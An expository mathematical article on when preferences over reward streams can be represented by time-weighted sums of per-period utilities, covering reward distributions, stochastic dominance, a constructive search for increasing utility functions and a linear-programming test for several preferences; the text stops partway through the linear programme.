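# When preferences over reward streams can be represented by a utility function on per-period rewards

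## Reward streams, reward distributions and what it means to represent a preference

In economics and decision theory, a utility function gives each option a number so that, of any two options, the one a decision-maker prefers has the higher number. Here the options are sequences of rewards, such as the yearly pay from each of two jobs. A function on whole sequences can nearly always represent preferences between them. Economists who model saving and computer scientists who train agents on rewards commonly make the stronger assumption that it is enough to give each single reward a number and add up the numbers, with a weight for each period.

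A *reward stream* is a sequence x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_T) that gives one reward for each of T periods. Rewards can be sums of money, but they can also be meals or kinds of weather; they need not be numbers. The *time weight* w_t is a positive number that fixes how much period t counts in the total. A *per-period utility function* u gives each reward a real number, and it gives the same number in whichever period the reward comes. The value of a stream is the weighted sum of these numbers:

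V(x) = w₁u(x₁) + w₂u(x₂) + … + w_T u(x_T) = Σ w_t u(x_t)

The function u *represents* a strict preference for x over y when V(x) > V(y). It represents a complete ranking when this holds for every strict preference in the ranking and V(x) = V(y) whenever the decision-maker is indifferent between x and y.

The weights are usually either equal across periods or set by geometric discounting. Under geometric discounting, each period's weight is a fixed fraction δ (the discount factor) of the previous period's, so the weights are 1, δ, δ² and so on. In both cases the weights are given and u is the unknown. If the weights could also be chosen, more preferences could be represented.

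### From a stream to a distribution

Take ten working days, each of them good, fair or bad, and give every day the weight 1/10. One possible stream is

(good, bad, fair, good, bad, fair, bad, good, fair, bad).

Its value has ten terms. Three of them contain u(good), three contain u(fair) and four contain u(bad), so the sum collapses to

V = 0.3 u(good) + 0.3 u(fair) + 0.4 u(bad).

The three coefficients make up the stream's *reward distribution*, which records, for each possible reward, the share of total time weight that falls on it. The general recipe has the same two steps. Add up the weights of all the periods in which the stream gives reward r, and call the result p(r). Then group the terms of the value by reward instead of by period:

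V(x) = Σ_t w_t u(x_t) = Σ_r p(r) u(r)

With discounting the shares need one more step. Suppose there are two periods and the discount factor is 0.5. The weights are 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5, and dividing by that total turns them into 2/3 and 1/3. The stream (good, bad) therefore puts 2/3 of its weight on good and 1/3 on bad, and its value is (2/3)u(good) + (1/3)u(bad). For the stream (bad, good) the shares change places. Dividing by 1.5 shrinks every value by the same factor and leaves the ranking alone, provided that all the streams cover the same periods. (If one stream were longer than another, the two would have different totals, and adding a constant to u could then reverse their order.)

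This regrouping implies that two streams with the same distribution have the same value, whatever u is. Under equal weights, every rearrangement of the ten days above has the distribution 0.3, 0.3, 0.4. If a person strictly prefers to have the good days at the end, no per-period utility function can represent that preference at those weights. With discounting, order can matter because moving a reward changes its share, but different streams can still have the same distribution. In an endless stream with discount factor 0.5, the periods have shares 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so one good day followed by bad days for ever puts half the weight on good, as does one bad day followed by good days for ever.

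### The same sum under risk

The sum Σ p(r)u(r) is also the formula for the expected utility of a lottery, where p(r) is the probability of reward r and u(r) is its utility. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes the usual way to reach this sum. An act leads to some consequence in each possible state of the world, and the probability of a consequence is the total probability of the states in which the act leads to it. The calculation for the ten days was the same, with periods in place of states, time weights in place of probabilities and rewards in place of consequences.

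Results on risk therefore carry over. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the central one. If preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then there is a function u on outcomes whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the decision-maker does. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means it can be changed only by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

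The proof also shows how to interpret the utilities. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) sketches the construction. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the decision-maker is indifferent between getting that outcome for sure and a lottery with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. For streams, the utility of a fair day is the share of good days that makes a mixture of good and bad days exactly as attractive as an unbroken run of fair days.

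Probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, but shares of ten equally weighted days can only be tenths. A decision-maker might prefer six good days and four bad ones to ten fair days, but prefer ten fair days to five good and five bad. That puts u(fair) between 0.5 and 0.6, and comparing ten fair days with other ten-day streams of only good and bad days cannot narrow the range. Theorems that require mixtures in every proportion therefore apply to streams only if time is divided finely enough or the decision-maker also ranks lotteries over streams. Results that depend only on the form of the sum carry over without either condition.

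### Dominance

One such thing is dominance, which concerns the order of the rewards and ignores their sizes. The *upper share* of a distribution at a reward r is the share that lies on r or on better rewards. One distribution *dominates* another when each of its upper shares is at least as large and at least one is larger. (In the literature on risk this is first-order stochastic dominance.) Compare the ten days above with ten days of which two are good, three fair and five bad, again with equal weights:

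| | Original ten days | Other ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Share on good | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share on fair | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Share on bad | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Upper share at good | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Upper share at fair | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Upper share at bad | 1 | 1 |

The original days dominate. Rewriting their value in terms of upper shares shows why this matters:

V = u(bad) + 0.6 [u(fair) − u(bad)] + 0.3 [u(good) − u(fair)]

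For the other ten days the coefficients are 0.5 and 0.2. We say u is *increasing* if it gives every better reward a strictly higher number. If u is increasing, both brackets are positive and the dominating stream has the higher value whatever the sizes of the two steps, so no increasing u can represent a preference for the dominated stream.

When neither distribution dominates the other, the ranking depends on the differences in utility between reward levels. A stream of four good and six bad days has upper shares of 0.4 at good and 0.4 at fair, while the original stream has 0.3 and 0.6. With u(bad) = 0 and u(good) = 1, the original stream has the higher value if u(fair) is above 1/3 and the lower value if u(fair) is below 1/3.

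### One preference, several preferences or a whole ranking

Whether a per-period utility function u exists depends on which preferences it must represent and which functions are allowed, and we have not yet specified either. The preferences may consist of one strict preference between two streams, a finite set of such preferences, or a complete ranking of all streams. The function u may be arbitrary, or it may have to be increasing.

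A single strict preference between two streams can be represented by a utility function u whenever the streams have different reward distributions. This u can be increasing unless the rejected stream dominates the chosen one, and a search that starts from the best reward finds such a function. Several preferences can each meet these conditions even though no single u represents them all. A complete ranking must meet further conditions, which do not always hold.

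Requiring u to be increasing keeps it consistent with any ranking of rewards the person has stated, though it can look like an extra assumption about taste. Suppose that a person picks the ten-day stream with more bad days. An unrestricted u can represent this choice by giving bad days a higher number than good ones. This is mathematically valid, but it implies that the labels "good" and "bad" were wrong, which they sometimes are. If the person has also said which rewards are better, however, that statement is also data, and the reversed u contradicts it.

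Suppose a weighted sum of per-period utilities u represents a complete ranking of reward streams, and the weights add up to 1. A stream that gives the same reward r in every period then has value u(r). So if one reward is "better" than another when the decision-maker prefers receiving it in every period, u is automatically increasing.

### Scoring rewards and scoring histories

So far the rewards have been given as part of the problem, and u only scores them. Some researchers instead start without rewards and study whether they can be constructed. They work in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which an agent learns by trying to collect as much reward as it can. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical reward, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. To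 test it, theorists start with preferences over histories, which are complete records of what the agent observed and did, and look for rewards to assign to each step that would represent those preferences.

How hard that is depends on what the number at a step may depend on. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, observe that if it may depend on the entire past, the hypothesis holds "trivially" for any preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Those axioms already supply a utility for each whole history. Let the reward for a step be the utility of the history with that step added, minus the utility of the history before it. Over three steps, which turn the empty history h₀ into h₁, h₂ and then h₃, the rewards add up to

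[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + [u(h₃) − u(h₂)] = u(h₃) − u(h₀).

When the rewards are summed, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the utility of the whole history, so dividing the history into steps adds nothing. An agent would generally need a complete memory of its past to compute such rewards. Bowling and colleagues need a further axiom to get a reward that depends only on the latest step.

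It is easy to find a utility function for whole histories. If a decision-maker can completely rank a finite set of histories, numbering them in order gives a utility function, as Drago, Mussi and Metelli note in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that whatever an agent has done, some utility function rates exactly that history above all others, so the claim that the agent maximises some utility over histories rules out no possible behaviour.

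This freedom has limits over an infinite horizon. *Utility versus Reward function*, an essay that compares rewards defined on histories with utilities defined on whole worlds, finds the two equivalent over a finite horizon but only partly so over an infinite one. Its counterexample is a utility that an agent obtains only by choosing the same action forever. The essay derives its rewards from the utility an agent would expect from following some fixed policy. If that policy ever departs from the required action, the expected utility is zero throughout and so is every reward, even though an agent that always chose that action would obtain the full utility.

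A per-period utility function is much more restricted than a score for whole histories. With three possible rewards and ten periods, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different streams, and a score for whole histories can give each one its own number. Under equal weights, a per-period utility function must give the same value to all streams with the same distribution of rewards, and there are only 66 such distributions. The function consists of three numbers, one for each reward, and two of them only set the scale. If u is increasing, the only remaining choice is where the utility of a fair day lies between that of a bad day and that of a good one. Because of these restrictions, the claim that a per-period utility function represents a given preference can be false, so it is worth testing.

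Representing a preference by a utility function on per-period rewards is also more restrictive than finding some reward for each step, because someone inventing rewards can score the same payment differently in different circumstances. In an example from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, an agent can reach a junction by either of two routes, and which exit it prefers depends on the route it took. All four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms permit this. Per-period scoring rules out the analogous pattern for rewards because it implies *separability*, which means that the ranking of two streams does not depend on the rewards in periods where they agree. For example, someone who prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0) must also prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0).

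Ordinary preferences can violate such a condition. *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (2023) considers a decision-maker who cares about total winnings, with utility ln(1 + total), and who chooses in each of two stages between a sure $400 and a gamble that pays $1,000 or nothing. In the second stage, this person gambles again after winning $1,000 in the first, but takes the sure $400 after winning nothing. The first reward changes the second choice even though it is common to both options. If each stage were scored separately, the first reward would cancel out of the comparison.

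If the payments are certain, however, ranking streams by ln(1 + total) is the same as ranking them by their totals, so under equal weights the per-period utility function u(r) = r represents that ranking. Summing ln(1 + r) over the payments would give a different ranking. The totals favour (1000, 0) over (400, 400), but the sum of the logarithms is about 6.9 for the first stream and 12.0 for the second.

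## Constructing a utility function for a single strict preference

Suppose a decision-maker strictly prefers stream x to stream y. Let p be the reward distribution of x and q the reward distribution of y. A stream's value depends only on its distribution, so a per-period utility function u represents the preference exactly when

Σ [p(r) − q(r)] u(r) > 0,

where the sum runs over all possible rewards. The two streams fix the shares p and q, and the utilities are the unknowns. If p and q are identical, every term is zero and no u can help. In every other case there are many solutions, and the harder task is to find one that respects the order of the rewards.

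### If any function will do

One solution is to set the utility of each reward to the difference between its two shares, u(r) = p(r) − q(r). The sum then becomes Σ [p(r) − q(r)]², which is positive because at least one difference is not zero. So some per-period utility function represents a single strict preference whenever the two distributions differ.

That function can rank the rewards absurdly. Take three possible rewards, 10, 5 and 0, and ten equally weighted periods. Write (2, 2, 6) for a stream in which 10 comes twice, 5 comes twice and 0 comes six times. Choice 1 is a preference for (2, 2, 6) over (1, 7, 2). Subtracting each reward's share of the rejected stream from its share of the chosen one gives u(10) = 0.1, u(5) = −0.5 and u(0) = 0.4. The chosen stream's average utility is higher by 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.42, as it should be, but the function puts getting nothing above getting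 10. The formula gives more utility to rewards that are more frequent in the chosen stream than in the rejected one, and the chosen stream has four more zeros but only one more 10.

A more natural reading of the same choice is that the person finds 10 far better than 5, and 5 only slightly better than 0. That would explain why they gave up five 5s and accepted four more 0s to get one more 10. An increasing utility function can represent this preference.

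### The best-reward-first search

Label the n possible rewards r_1, r_2, …, r_n from best to worst. Let P_k and Q_k be the upper shares of p and q at r_k, meaning their total shares on r_k and all better rewards. Both upper shares equal 1 at the worst reward, so only the first n − 1 pairs need to be compared.

1. Start at the best reward, with k = 1.
2. If P_k > Q_k, stop there.
3. If not, move down to the next reward and compare again. If no reward before the last one gives a stop, no increasing function represents the preference.
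4. After a stop at k, give r_k and every better reward the number 1, and give every worse reward the number 0.
5. This function has a single step and is flat elsewhere, so it is not yet increasing. Add a small step of size ε between every other pair of neighbouring rewards.

Choice 2, a preference for (1, 6, 3) over (2, 2, 6), shows how the search can go past the best reward. These are the upper shares for both choices:

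| | Choice 1, chosen (2, 2, 6) | Choice 1, rejected (1, 7, 2) | Choice 2, chosen (1, 6, 3) | Choice 2, rejected (2, 2, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper share at 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Upper share at 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Upper share at 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In Choice 1, the search stops at the first level, 10, because 0.2 is more than 0.1. Before the small steps are added, the function gives 1 to a reward of 10 and 0 to the other two, so it measures how often the best reward comes. In Choice 2, the chosen stream has fewer 10s, so the search moves down to 5 and stops there because 0.7 is more than 0.4. The function now gives 1 to both 10 and 5, so it measures how often the person gets anything.

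With only three rewards it is easy to find every increasing function that works. Fix the scale with u(10) = 1 and u(0) = 0, and only u(5) is free. Choice 1 requires

0.2 + 0.2 u(5) > 0.1 + 0.7 u(5), which means u(5) < 0.2.

Choice 2 requires

0.1 + 0.6 u(5) > 0.2 + 0.2 u(5), which means u(5) > 0.25.

Both bounds are rates of exchange. In Choice 1 the person gave up five 5s for one 10, so a 5 must be worth less than a fifth of a 10. In Choice 2 the person gave up one 10 for four 5s, so a 5 must be worth more than a quarter of a 10. (The two ranges do not overlap, which becomes a problem once a single function has to represent both choices.)

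The Marschak triangle represents distributions over three rewards as points, with the rewards at its corners. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (Heo, Manjunath and Alva, 2026) divides the distributions around a given point into four cones. One cone holds the distributions that dominate the point, another holds those it dominates, and the other two hold those that dominance cannot rank against it. Under any increasing u, the distributions as good as the point lie on a straight line through those last two cones, and changing u(5) tilts the line. Compared with the rejected distribution, the chosen one puts more weight on both extreme rewards in Choice 1 and more weight on the middle reward in Choice 2. The two chosen distributions therefore lie in different cones, and representing the two choices requires tilting the line in opposite directions.

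### Why the search works

The proof regroups the value of a stream by steps in utility, as the previous section did for ten days of weather. The share on a single reward is the difference between two neighbouring upper shares, p(r_k) = P_k − P_{k−1}, with P_0 = 0. Substitute this into Σ p(r)u(r) and collect the terms that contain the same upper share. The result is

Σ p(r)u(r) = u(r_n) + Σ P_k [u(r_k) − u(r_{k+1})],

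where k now runs from 1 to n − 1. The same formula holds for q. Subtracting one from the other removes u(r_n) and leaves

Σ p(r)u(r) − Σ q(r)u(r) = Σ [u(r_k) − u(r_{k+1})] (P_k − Q_k).

Each term is a step in utility multiplied by a gap between upper shares. The two streams determine the gaps, but we can choose the step sizes. Every step must be positive for u to be increasing.

Suppose that the search stops at a reward where the gap is d > 0, and let S be the sum of the gaps at all the other levels. The constructed function has a step of 1 where the search stopped and steps of ε elsewhere, so the chosen stream is ahead by

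d + εS.

If S is zero or positive, any positive ε will do. If S is negative, ε must be smaller than d/|S|. A cruder bound avoids computing S. No gap can be below −1, and there are n − 2 other levels, so any ε below d/(n − 2) is safe. (With only two rewards there are no other levels and no need for ε.)

In Choice 1, d is 0.1 and S is −0.4, so ε can be anything below 0.25. The utilities of 10, 5 and 0 are then 1 + ε, ε and 0. Dividing them all by 1 + ε brings u(10) back to 1 and gives u(5) = ε/(1 + ε). This is below 0.2 exactly when ε is below 0.25, which agrees with the direct calculation.

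If the search reaches the end without stopping, every gap is zero or negative. Every step of an increasing function is positive, so no term in the sum is positive and the chosen stream cannot have the higher utility. Either all the gaps are zero and the distributions are identical, or at least one gap is negative and q dominates p.

A preference for (1, 4, 5) over (2, 4, 4) fails in this way. The chosen stream has upper shares of 0.1 and 0.5 at the rewards 10 and 5, against 0.2 and 0.6 for the rejected one. Its lead is

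−0.1 [u(10) − u(5)] − 0.1 [u(5) − u(0)] = −0.1 [u(10) − u(0)].

The utility of 5 cancels out, so the chosen stream has lower utility than the other by a tenth of the difference in utility between the best and worst rewards.

MIT's lecture notes *Stochastic Dominance* explain this direction of the result by replacing each outcome of the dominated lottery with the outcome at the same rank in the dominating one. For streams with equal weights, this amounts to sorting both from best to worst and comparing them place by place. The chosen stream becomes 10, 5, 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and the rejected one becomes 10, 10, 5, 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0. The rejected stream is better in the second and sixth places and equal in the rest, so anyone who prefers better rewards and does not care when they come should choose it.

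The two halves of the proof together show that some increasing per-period utility function represents a strict preference for x over y if and only if at least one upper share of x is larger than the corresponding upper share of y. In other words, the two distributions must differ and y must not dominate x.

### The standard theorem behind it

The search constructively proves one half of the standard theorem on first-order stochastic dominance. Under this theorem, one distribution dominates another exactly when every increasing utility function gives it the higher expected value. The survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* traces uses of dominance back to 1932 and dates its wide development to 1969–1970.

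Textbook proofs usually assume smooth utility functions and continuous distributions, which do not fit ten days with three possible rewards. *Characterization of Stochastic Dominance for Discrete Random Variables* (Courtault, Crettez and Hayek, 2006) proves the result for finitely many outcomes. The proof regroups the sum in the same way, by Abel's lemma, and uses a function that is flat except for one step to show that dominance is necessary. Because that function is non-decreasing but not strictly increasing, the paper extends the result to strictly increasing functions by a limit argument: an inequality that holds for all strictly increasing functions must also hold for the step functions they approach. The bound on ε lets a reader write down a suitable function's values, while the limit argument only shows that such a function exists.

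Lecture notes from Princeton University use an ε of this kind in the continuous case. To show that one distribution does not dominate another, they use a utility function with a slope of 1 wherever the other distribution is ahead and a very small positive slope everywhere else. The best-reward-first search instead uses only one of the places where the preferred distribution is ahead.

The same notes define dominance as a strict lead at every level between the lowest and the highest, apart from isolated points. This is too strict for finitely many rewards. The stream (2, 3, 5) beats (1, 4, 5) under every increasing u, although their upper shares at 5 are both 0.5. The condition given by Courtault and colleagues fits this case because it requires only no deficit at any level and a lead at one or more. Under the stricter definition, someone could conclude that (2, 3, 5) does not dominate (1,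 4, 5) and search in vain for an increasing u that represents the opposite preference.

The proof doesn't require the rewards to be amounts of money. Heo and colleagues study how to allocate indivisible objects by lottery when a planner may know only how each person ranks the objects. As *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) also explains, one lottery dominates another when every utility function that fits the person's ranking favours the first. The search likewise requires only the order of the rewards and their shares.

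### How many functions fit one preference

When there are three rewards and neither stream dominates the other, the chosen stream is ahead at one level and behind at the other. In this case, where the search starts doesn't matter, but it can matter when there are four rewards.

Suppose each of ten days is excellent, good, fair or bad, and a person prefers the stream with counts (2, 1, 5, 2), listed from excellent to bad, to the one with counts (1, 4, 1, 4). The upper shares at excellent, good and fair are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 for the preferred stream and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 for the other. The best-reward-first search stops at excellent, where 0.2 is more than 0.1. With ε = 0.1, the utilities from excellent to bad are 1.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, as if the person prized excellent days and cared little about the rest. A search that starts from the worst reward stops at the boundary between bad and fair, where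 0.8 is more than 0.6. The utilities are then 1.2, 1.1, 1 and 0, as if the person mainly wanted to avoid bad days.

Both functions represent the preference. The first gives the two streams values of 0.31 and 0.21, and the second gives them 0.85 and 0.66. But the functions rank some other streams differently. For example, the first ranks a mixture of five excellent and five bad days above ten fair days, with a value of 0.6 for the mixture and 0.1 for the fair days. The second ranks the fair days higher, with a value of 1 compared with 0.6 for the mixture.

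Everything that this one preference establishes about an increasing u fits in a single inequality. Let a be the step in utility from good to excellent, b the step from fair to good and c the step from bad to fair. The gaps are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2, so u represents the preference when

0.1a − 0.2b + 0.2c > 0, or b < a/2 + c.

The preference therefore excludes only functions in which the step from fair to good is large compared with the other two steps. Equally spaced utilities, for example, are consistent with the preference. Starting from the best reward is a convention that makes the search reproducible, and it does not imply that the person especially values that reward.

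It is even clearer that a single preference is weak evidence when there are ten equally weighted periods and the rewards are 10, 5 and 0. The gap when the search stops is then at least 0.1, so ε = 0.05 is always small enough, and the search can produce only two functions. One gives 10, 5 and 0 the utilities 1.05, 0.05 and 0, and the other gives them 1.05, 1 and 0. If any increasing function can represent a given single preference, at least one of these two does. With n rewards, n − 1 such functions are enough.

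Recovering one particular reward function requires far more information than the best-reward-first search, which uses one comparison and takes the time weights as given. Bowling and colleagues, whose work on the reward hypothesis came up in the previous section, give an efficient algorithm that constructs a reward function and a discount factor from a whole preference relation over distributions of histories, provided the relation satisfies five axioms.

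### A similar comparison with a different purpose

Researchers who study lotteries over houses use a relation that resembles the search, called *downward lexicographic* comparison. *Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (2015) defines it this way. A person compares two lotteries house by house, starting with the most preferred, and prefers the lottery that gives the higher probability at the first house where they differ. Applied to shares of time, this is the leximax ranking, which a later section covers.

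The downward lexicographic relation generates preferences, while the search takes a preference as given and looks for a utility function that fits it. In Choice 2, the relation ranks (2, 2, 6) above (1, 6, 3) because it has more 10s, regardless of the lower rewards. The person prefers (1, 6, 3), so the search continues past the deficit at 10 and looks for a lead further down. The search also compares upper shares rather than shares on single rewards, because a single step in utility can favour the chosen stream only if a surplus at one level outweighs any deficit above it.

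When the person's preference agrees with downward lexicographic comparison, the search stops at the first reward where the shares differ. The two distributions are the same above that reward, so the one with the larger share at that reward also has the larger upper share.

### How the time weights change the answer

A stream's distribution depends on the time weights, so the search can succeed for a preference under one set of weights and fail for the same preference under another.

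Suppose a person prefers the two-period reward stream (0, 10) to (10, 0). If the periods have equal weight, both streams give the same distribution over rewards, so no utility function can represent the preference. With a discount factor of 0.5, the reward of 10 has 1/3 of the total weight in the preferred stream and 2/3 in the rejected one, so the rejected stream dominates. A utility function can still represent the preference, but only if it assigns a higher value to 0 than to 10. If the second period has twice the weight of the first, the shares are swapped and every increasing utility function represents the preference.

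Standard models exclude weights that grow over time. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024), for example, requires a discount factor of at most 1. In such a model, the preference for (0, 10) over (10, 0) conflicts with every increasing u. Representing it requires changing the weights, giving up the claim that 10 is better than 0, or no longer adding separate utilities for the two periods. The preference alone gives no reason to choose one of these options over the others.

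Discounting can also make a preference representable. With three equally weighted periods, no utility function represents a preference for (5, 10, 0) over (10, 0, 5), because both streams contain the same three rewards. A discount factor of 0.9 gives the periods weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Both streams have the same total weight, so the weights can be compared without converting them to shares. The chosen stream has less weight on the reward 10 (0.9 against 1), so the search moves to rewards of at least 5. There the chosen stream has more weight (1 + 0.9 = 1.9 against 1 + 0.81 = 1.81), so the search stops.

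With u(10) = 1 and u(0) = 0, the preference requires

u(5) + δ > 1 + δ²u(5), which means u(5) > 1/(1 + δ).

At δ = 0.9 the bound is about 0.53. As δ approaches 1 the bound falls towards 0.5, but at δ = 1 no value of u(5) works. The lead the function must produce is (1 − δ)[(1 + δ)u(5) − 1], which shrinks to zero as the weights become equal. A small error in the assumed discount factor can therefore change whether a suitable function exists, even though it hardly changes which values of u(5) are suitable.

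### Rewards that the person has only partly ranked

So far every pair of rewards had a known order, but often only some pairs do. Suppose each workday has high or low pay and short or long hours. High pay with short hours is best and low pay with long hours is worst, but the person has not said whether high pay with long hours is better than low pay with short hours. *Dynamic Programming* (2024), a textbook on decisions over time, defines dominance for such partial orders, and the search also extends to them.

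Upper shares at single rewards no longer suffice, so we use *upper sets* instead. An upper set contains, along with any reward in it, every better reward. Some increasing function represents the preference if and only if the chosen distribution puts more weight than the rejected one on some upper set. To construct such a function, we assign 1 to every reward in that set and 0 to the rest, then add to each reward's value a small ε times the number of rewards worse than that one. For the converse, we list the values of any increasing u from highest to lowest. The rewards with at least a given value form an upper set, so if the chosen stream is ahead on no upper set, the earlier sum again has no positive term and u does not represent the preference.

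Each stream is written as the number of days of each kind, in the order high pay and short hours, high pay and long hours, low pay and short hours, low pay and long hours. Suppose the person prefers (1, 5, 1, 3) to (2, 1, 5, 2). The preferred stream has fewer days of the best kind, more of the worst, and fewer with short hours. But it has six days with high pay while the other has three, and the days with high pay form an upper set, so an increasing utility function can represent this preference.

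Any increasing function that represents this choice must also give high pay with long hours a higher utility than low pay with short hours. If low pay with short hours were better, the upper shares would be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the chosen stream and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 for the rejected one, so the rejected stream would dominate. If the two outcomes were equally good, the rejected stream would still dominate, with upper shares of 0.2 and 0.8 against 0.1 and 0.7.

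An incomplete ranking can require more comparisons. A complete ranking of n rewards requires n − 1, but if no reward is ranked above any other, all 2ⁿ sets of rewards are upper sets. In that case the condition reduces to the one for unrestricted functions, because any two different distributions put different weights on some set, and the one that puts less weight on that set puts more on the remaining rewards.

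### Infinitely many possible rewards

If rewards can be any amount of money, there is no next reward to move down to, and there may be no best one to start from. But two streams with finitely many periods contain only finitely many amounts, so the search can run on those amounts alone. Joining the resulting utilities with straight lines, and continuing with a positive slope beyond both ends, gives an increasing utility function on all amounts.

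An endless stream can contain infinitely many different rewards. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5, so that the periods have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A person prefers the stream (1, 2, 3, …) to one that gives a reward of 2 in every period. The preferred stream has no best reward. The function u(r) = r does not represent this preference, because it gives both streams a value of exactly 2.

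The remedy is to test thresholds without going through them in order. MacIver proves the dominance theorem for real-valued outcomes this way in *A theorem on dominance of random variables*. If one distribution has more weight than another at or above some number t, a function that is 0 below t and 1 from t upward gives it the higher value. In the example, t = 3 works because the growing stream has a quarter of its weight on rewards of at least 3 and the constant stream has none.

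The step function again needs a small addition to make it strictly increasing, and this time the addition must be bounded. For nonnegative rewards, r/(1 + r) works. It increases with r but stays between 0 and 1, so its averages under the two distributions differ by at most 1. Adding ε times this function therefore cannot reverse the order if ε is smaller than the gap at t. With ε = 0.1 in the example, the growing stream has a value of about 0.31 and the constant stream about 0.07.

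Adding an unbounded function could fail, because some streams have no finite value under it. For example, under u(r) = r, a stream that pays 2, 4, 8 and so on at the same discount factor has a value of 1 + 1 + 1 + …. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) therefore defines dominance by the increasing functions "for which the two expectations are well defined". With that restriction, the exact condition still holds: some increasing u represents the preference if and only if the chosen distribution is ahead at some threshold. However, a search for such a threshold is no longer guaranteed to end. Finding one proves that a function exists, but proving that none exists requires showing that the chosen distribution is behind or level at infinitely many thresholds, which takes an argument about the two distributions as a whole.

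## Testing several preferences at once

No single increasing function u represents both Choice 1 and Choice 2. Preferring (2, 2, 6) to (1, 7, 2) requires u(5) < 0.2, while preferring (1, 6, 3) to (2, 2, 6) requires u(5) > 0.25.

Counting the rewards shows the same conflict without using utilities. Pooled together, the two chosen streams contain three 10s, eight 5s and nine 0s, and the two rejected streams contain three 10s, nine 5s and eight 0s. The rejected pool dominates the chosen pool because it has the same rewards except for a 5 in place of one 0. Every increasing function therefore gives the rejected pool a larger total. No such function can represent both choices, because that would require the chosen pool to have the larger total.

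This conflict is easy to spot because (2, 2, 6) appears in both choices. Someone who prefers (1, 6, 3) to (2, 2, 6), and (2, 2, 6) to (1, 7, 2), should by transitivity prefer (1, 6, 3) to (1, 7, 2), which would mean choosing a 0 over a 5.

If u need not be increasing, the function with u(10) = −3.5, u(5) = 0 and u(0) = 1 fits both choices. The chosen and rejected streams then average −0.1 and −0.15 in Choice 1, and −0.05 and −0.1 in Choice 2. Adding the two inequalities gives u(0) > u(5), and Choice 2 then requires u(5) > u(10), so every function that fits both choices ranks smaller rewards above larger ones.

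### A test for any number of preferences

Suppose a person has m strict preferences, and in the j-th of them the chosen stream has distribution p_j and the rejected stream has distribution q_j. Give each preference a weight λ_j that is zero or positive, with the weights adding up to 1. The *chosen mix* is Σ λ_j p_j, and the *rejected mix* is Σ λ_j q_j with the same weights. Then:

- Some per-period utility function represents all m preferences unless, for some weights, the two mixes are equal.
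- Some increasing one represents them all unless, for some weights, the rejected mix equals or dominates the chosen mix.

With m = 1 these are the conditions from the previous section.

To prove the statement about unrestricted functions, let d_j be the list of differences p_j(r) − q_j(r), one for each reward r, and write d_j · u for Σ [p_j(r) − q_j(r)] u(r). We need a u that makes every d_j · u positive. If the two mixes are equal for some weights λ_j, then Σ λ_j d_j = 0, so Σ λ_j (d_j · u) = 0 for every u. No u can then make every d_j · u positive, because a weighted average of positive numbers cannot be zero.

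The converse is Gordan's theorem. In the form given by the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Motzkin transposition theorem*, exactly one of two systems has a solution: either non-negative weights, not all zero, make the differences cancel, or some u has a positive product with every one of them. A geometric proof also produces the function. Consider the set of all mixes Σ λ_j d_j. If zero is not in this set, the set has a point closest to zero, and we take the entries of that point as the utilities u. For any j and any fraction t between 0 and 1, the point u + t(d_j − u) is also in the set, so it can't be closer to zero than u is:

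|u|² + 2t u · (d_j − u) + t² |d_j − u|² ≥ |u|².

Subtracting |u|² from both sides, dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives u · (d_j − u) ≥ 0, so d_j · u is at least |u|² and therefore positive. With only one preference, the set contains a single point and the construction gives u(r) = p(r) − q(r), the formula at the start of the previous section.

To test for an increasing u, Polisson, Quah and Renou, in *Online Appendix to Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, add to the list a strict preference for receiving the better of two rewards in every period over receiving the worse one in every period. One such preference for each pair of neighbouring rewards is enough. If the longer list fails the unrestricted test, some weights λ_j on the original preferences and μ_k on the added ones make all the differences cancel. The added preference between r_k and r_{k+1} raises the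 upper share at r_k by one and changes no other upper share. The chosen mix of the original preferences must therefore have an upper share at each r_k exactly μ_k below that of the rejected mix, so the rejected mix equals or dominates it. (The λ_j can't all be zero, because the μ_k would then have to be zero as well.) Conversely, if the rejected mix equals or dominates the chosen one, every increasing u gives it at least as high a value, so no increasing u can represent all the preferences.

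Fishburn proved a general version of this result that also covers weak preferences in *Separation theorems and expected utilities* (1975). *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) traces the approach to an earlier paper by Scott, perhaps the first to build a model of choice from simple separation arguments.

### Running the test as a linear programme

Trying every possible set of weights is impossible, but a linear programme avoids the need. It maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly. Here the unknowns are the utilities and a margin t:

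maximise t, subject to

- Σ [p_j(r) − q_j(r)] u(r) ≥ t for every preference j,
- u(r_k) − u(r_{k+1}) ≥ t for every pair of neighbouring rewards,
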